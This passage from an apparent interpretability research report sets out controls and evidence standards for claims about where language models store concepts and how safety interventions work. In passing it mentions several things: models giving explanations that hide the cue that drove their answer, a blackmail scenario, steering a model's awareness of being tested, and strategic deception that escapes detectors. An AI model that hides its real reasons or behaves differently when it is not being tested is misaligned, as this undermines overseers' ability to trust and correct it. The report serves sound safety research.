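| The safety intervention worked through S | Most of the change in behaviour passes through S, and restoring S undoes most of it | The same two tests at random sites, and a sham intervention of equal size | Both shares are close to zero |

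A claim that fails a control is unsupported, but it could still be true. If a probe does just as well with shuffled labels in one small experiment, a larger experiment might still support the claim. Under the formal rule in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a result that fails its control means "not established" for that intervention at that site, and never that the model lacks the mechanism.

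The claims are ordered roughly from those that need the least evidence to those that need the most, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, weights could store a fact in a form that no simple probe can read from the activations they produce. The claim about a safety intervention is about a change to the model, so it can be true even if S stores nothing.

Most of the requirements for the first four claims come from published proposals. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on arbitrary labels, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with those of randomized networks, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommended copying activations in both directions. Eftekharizadeh proposed comparing donors with different values of the concept, and Wang and Veitch proposed comparing the best interventions at each site. The order of the claims, the requirements for storage and for safety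 interventions, and the rule below for choosing the number of random sites are new to this report and based on the experiments in earlier sections.

### Controls that remove only the concept

A good control removes the concept and keeps everything else that might produce the result. Eftekharizadeh shows how much this matters with an experiment on whether models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it.

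The models answered multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models were asked why they had chosen it, fewer than 2% of the explanations mentioned the expert in three of the four models tested. A model could still be using the cue internally while it writes its explanation, and each of the usual kinds of evidence seemed at first to show this.

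The search for important components had already worked on the run that produces the answer, in an earlier experiment with a different kind of cue. The top 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as random sets of the same kinds of components from the same layers (about 32%). In the run that produces the explanation, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones. But on a separate set of questions, the ratio was 1.85 and the effect was only 0.57 times its own spread. The standard required at least 2 on both measures.

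The result for the answer was also less reliable than it looked. It came from only 35 questions, and the ratio fell to 1.28 when Eftekharizadeh rescored it over the full sequence. With that scoring, one random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the model's prediction at the start of the explanation by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had endorsed a different option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the expert had endorsed.

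The same control works for facts. If someone inserts the Eiffel Tower's activation into the Space Needle run and "Seattle" becomes less likely, they should also try the activation for Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle. If that lowers the probability of "Seattle" just as much, the effect has little to do with the city.

The third test used a direction fitted to predict which option the expert had endorsed. The direction predicted differences between cues with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, and in the model with the largest effect, editing along it did more than editing along random directions with the same statistical shape as the activations. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The standard required this share to be reliably below half, so the fitted direction did not meet it.

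A control for a learned direction should go through the same fitting procedure as the direction. A random direction shows the effect of an arbitrary edit, while a scrambled one also shows what the fitting procedure adds. Eftekharizadeh also measures how much each edit changes the activation, because two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes. That check weakened the only result that passed, which was in Llama-3.2-1B. Changing the cue had also changed both which option the expert endorsed and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the experiment could not separate the two.

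For learned directions, the standard also needs the reference proposed by Tanyel and Ayvaz. Their check has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at S, alone or together with one other region of the same layer, and take whichever works better.
2. Divide the learned direction's effect by this. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If whole-state patching has no reliable positive effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses S.

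In the film-review example, the learned direction at the word "sweet" in layer 8 had 0.53 times the effect of replacing the whole prompt, close to the 0.54 for whole-state patching. At "cherished" in layer 10, the two effects had already differed widely, and their ratio was still 8.5 after allowing for a second region. The check compares only the sizes of effects, so it cannot show whether the direction is the one the model uses for sentiment.

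Patching a single site can show no effect even when the model uses that site. Suppose three attention heads each carry the city, and any two of them are enough for the right answer. Restoring one head in a corrupted run changes nothing because one copy is too few, and corrupting one head in a clean run changes nothing because two copies remain. Refuting the claim that the model uses a site therefore requires patching several sites together.

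### Comparing S with other sites

Claims that a site matters more than others often have to be weakened when the method changes. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models by multiplying activations by gradients, then ablated the top-scoring fraction and measured the damage to each language. Both sets of neurons reliably showed the expected selectivity in only five models. The sum of the two selectivities was reliably positive in all 17, which supports a weaker claim about language-specific structure. When the researchers also changed the method for scoring neurons, the results supported only the claim that most models have some localizable language-specific structure, and the language it favoured depended on the scoring method.

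The number of random sites should depend on how specific the claim is. If S were an ordinary site chosen without the test data, it would beat all 19 of 19 random sites about one time in 20, so 19 controls can support the claim that S is better than typical sites. A claim that S is the *only* site needs far more controls, as the editing experiment on truthfulness shows.

### What one successful edit is worth

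In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 5 of 24 randomly chosen attention heads allowed edits as effective as training the same matrices throughout the model. Suppose we now edit a further head and succeed. To work out how far this raises the chance that the head stores truthfulness, we have to make some assumptions:

- Exactly one of the model's 1,024 heads stores truthfulness, and each is equally likely to be the one before the test.
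- The storage head would always pass the test.
- Other heads pass as often as the 24 random ones did.

The likelihood ratio of a success is then

P(pass | storage head) ÷ P(pass | other head) = 1 ÷ (5/24) = 4.8

The starting odds are 1 to 1,023, so the new odds are 4.8 to 1,023, or a chance of about 0.5%. Counting gives the same answer. If we tested every head, we would expect the storage head and about 213 others to pass, so a head that passes has roughly a 1 in 214 chance of being the storage head.

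The ratio of 4.8 is the highest possible for a rate of 5 in 24, because it assumes the storage head always passes. If the storage head passed only 80% of the time, the ratio would be 3.84. The rate of 5 in 24 is also uncertain because the sample is small. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 40%, which puts the ratio between about 2.5 and 11. Even a ratio of 11 leaves the chance at about 1%.

The assumption that there is only one storage head matters most. If all of the roughly 214 heads that can pass held part of the model's information about truthfulness, a success would correctly identify a head that stores some of it, but the claim that truthfulness is stored only there would still be false.

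A failed edit is stronger evidence than a successful one, so editing is more useful for eliminating candidate heads than for confirming one. Under the assumptions above, a failure rules the head out completely. Even if the storage head passes only 80% of the time, a failure cuts the odds that the tested head is the storage head to about a quarter of their previous value.

The evidence would be too weak to support the claim even if none of the 24 random heads had passed. The true pass rate could still be as high as about 12%, so the likelihood ratio might be only 8.5. Raising a prior probability of 1 in 1,024 to even odds takes a ratio of 1,023, which would require testing nearly every head or finding other evidence first.

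Other evidence can help a lot if it is independent. In the planted-storage experiment, selection by the Hard Concrete method raised the odds that a GPT-2 XL neuron was a planted one by a factor of about 42. If some test of attention heads were as informative, passing both tests would multiply the odds by about 202 and raise the chance to 16%. We can multiply the two factors only if neither result makes the other more likely once we know whether the head is the storage head. Choosing heads by probing and then editing them with vectors from the same activations would break this condition.

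### Evidence for storage

The most direct test of where a network stores a fact is to swap weights in both directions between a model that learned the fact and one that did not, using the kind of swap Nief and colleagues made for invented films.

Unlike ablation, swapping weights between two models can distinguish a component that stores a concept from one that only relays it. An attention head that copies whatever city it receives should have nearly the same weights in both models, so swapping them would change little. The two models must share most of their training, as a fine-tuned model and its original do, because separately trained networks can have the same abilities in different places and their weights are not interchangeable.

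"Not elsewhere" is the hardest part to establish. Removing the weights at S can show only that the rest of the model cannot supply the answer under the conditions tested. Other wordings or retraining might still bring it out. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, retraining recovered some of the athletes' original sports. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require those heads to be unique, or at least necessary. If other heads can produce the same behaviour, watching those few is not enough.

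For most facts that a large model learned in its original training, no suitable comparison model exists. Tests with planted storage can show how often a localization method finds the right weights under favourable conditions, which gives a rough likelihood ratio to apply elsewhere. But without the comparison model, researchers should claim only that S is the best-supported candidate among the sites they tested.

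### Evidence for a safety intervention

The share of an effect that passes through a site, described in the previous section, shows how changing a model alters its behaviour, but not that the original model used that site for the behaviour.

Tanyel and Ayvaz raise this as an open problem. Training rewards an edit for its effect on a behaviour, so the edit may suppress the behaviour through a route the model did not previously use and leave the original route in place. Suppose both shares for one attention head are 95%, but in the original model, copying that head's activation between prompts that do and do not lead to harmful answers changes nothing. The edit worked through the head, but it probably added a new way of blocking harmful answers. A prompt that avoids the block could still trigger whatever produced those answers before.

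A developer who claims that an intervention acted at the *right* site also needs evidence that the behaviour depended on S in the original model. Whole-state patching before the intervention can provide this evidence. A sham intervention, like the bookshelf vector in the blackmail scenario, instead tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed the behaviour.

### Setting the pass marks in advance

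None of these controls works properly if researchers choose the site or the threshold after seeing the results. A test with a 5% false positive rate, run at 30 independent sites, has a 79% chance of giving at least one false positive. Eftekharizadeh therefore chose each layer by how well a direction predicted the cue there, before looking at the effect of any intervention, and analysed the final test data only once.

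*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends numerical pass marks because, without them, researchers can quietly narrow a failing claim until it fits the data, and the failure is then uninformative. The paper credits its use of pass marks with the finding that attribution patching scores ran opposite to the measured effects of patches near the end of training.

### When the standard costs too much

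The evidence for the lower claims takes little compute to gather, though few researchers may have the resources to gather all the evidence described here. The check by Tanyel and Ayvaz takes at most five patched forward passes per pair of prompts and no gradients, so 100 pairs need at most 500 passes. Shuffling labels means fitting the same probe a few more times.

The work required rises steeply from there. Finding the best edit at S and at 24 random heads takes 25 training runs, and covering every head in the truthfulness experiment would take 1,024. A storage claim may require training a second model. The objection is right about exploratory work, where the aim is to find candidates worth testing, and about storage claims in the largest models. Joshi and colleagues likewise say that their checklist should not discourage exploration, and they prefer a narrow claim with clear limits to a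 broad one with the same evidence.

A team that can't gather the evidence for a large claim has reason to make a smaller one. If it can only do patching, it can report that the model uses S on the prompts it tested. The objection that stronger evidence is too hard to gather is weakest when others will rely on the result, for instance when a developer releases a model's weights because unlearning has supposedly removed dangerous knowledge.

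Authors can also treat a standard as a formality. Lin and Liu acknowledge that some might fill a section on assumptions with boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to look for real tests. Boilerplate is less likely when authors state in advance what numerical result would refute their claim.

### When a method works without a storage claim

Safety work may not need localization claims at all. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the company's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, partly because of self-repair. The team now works on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for a larger goal, and judges methods by their results on these tasks. In its main example, researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, and got a useful result with a very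 incomplete understanding of the model.

The location of a concept is irrelevant when the result people care about can be measured directly. For example, a probe meant to flag dangerous requests should be judged by how many it catches and how many harmless ones it flags on realistic data. Practical tests can also correct beliefs about a model's internals. One team had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but such tests showed that they mostly did not. The team's earlier measure, how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, had not shown whether the method was useful.

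The objection fails when the conclusion depends on how the method worked. The steering experiment is an example, because its value lay in explaining why the model had behaved well. Google DeepMind says that distinguishing suppressed awareness from side effects of the intervention is a core problem. The team also warns against optimizing too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

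Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. That seems too strong, because varied tests can justify trust in a method without any account of its internals, much as trials can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. Their argument is persuasive where nobody can run the relevant test, as with models that do not exist yet or behaviour that a model shows only when it is not being tested. In those cases, evidence about the mechanism has to make up for the missing tests.

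A developer who reports that unlearning reduced a model's score on a hazardous chemistry test to chance needs only the test result. If the developer also concludes that nobody with the weights could recover the knowledge, that is a claim about storage, and it requires attempts to recover the knowledge by retraining and evidence about which weights still hold it.
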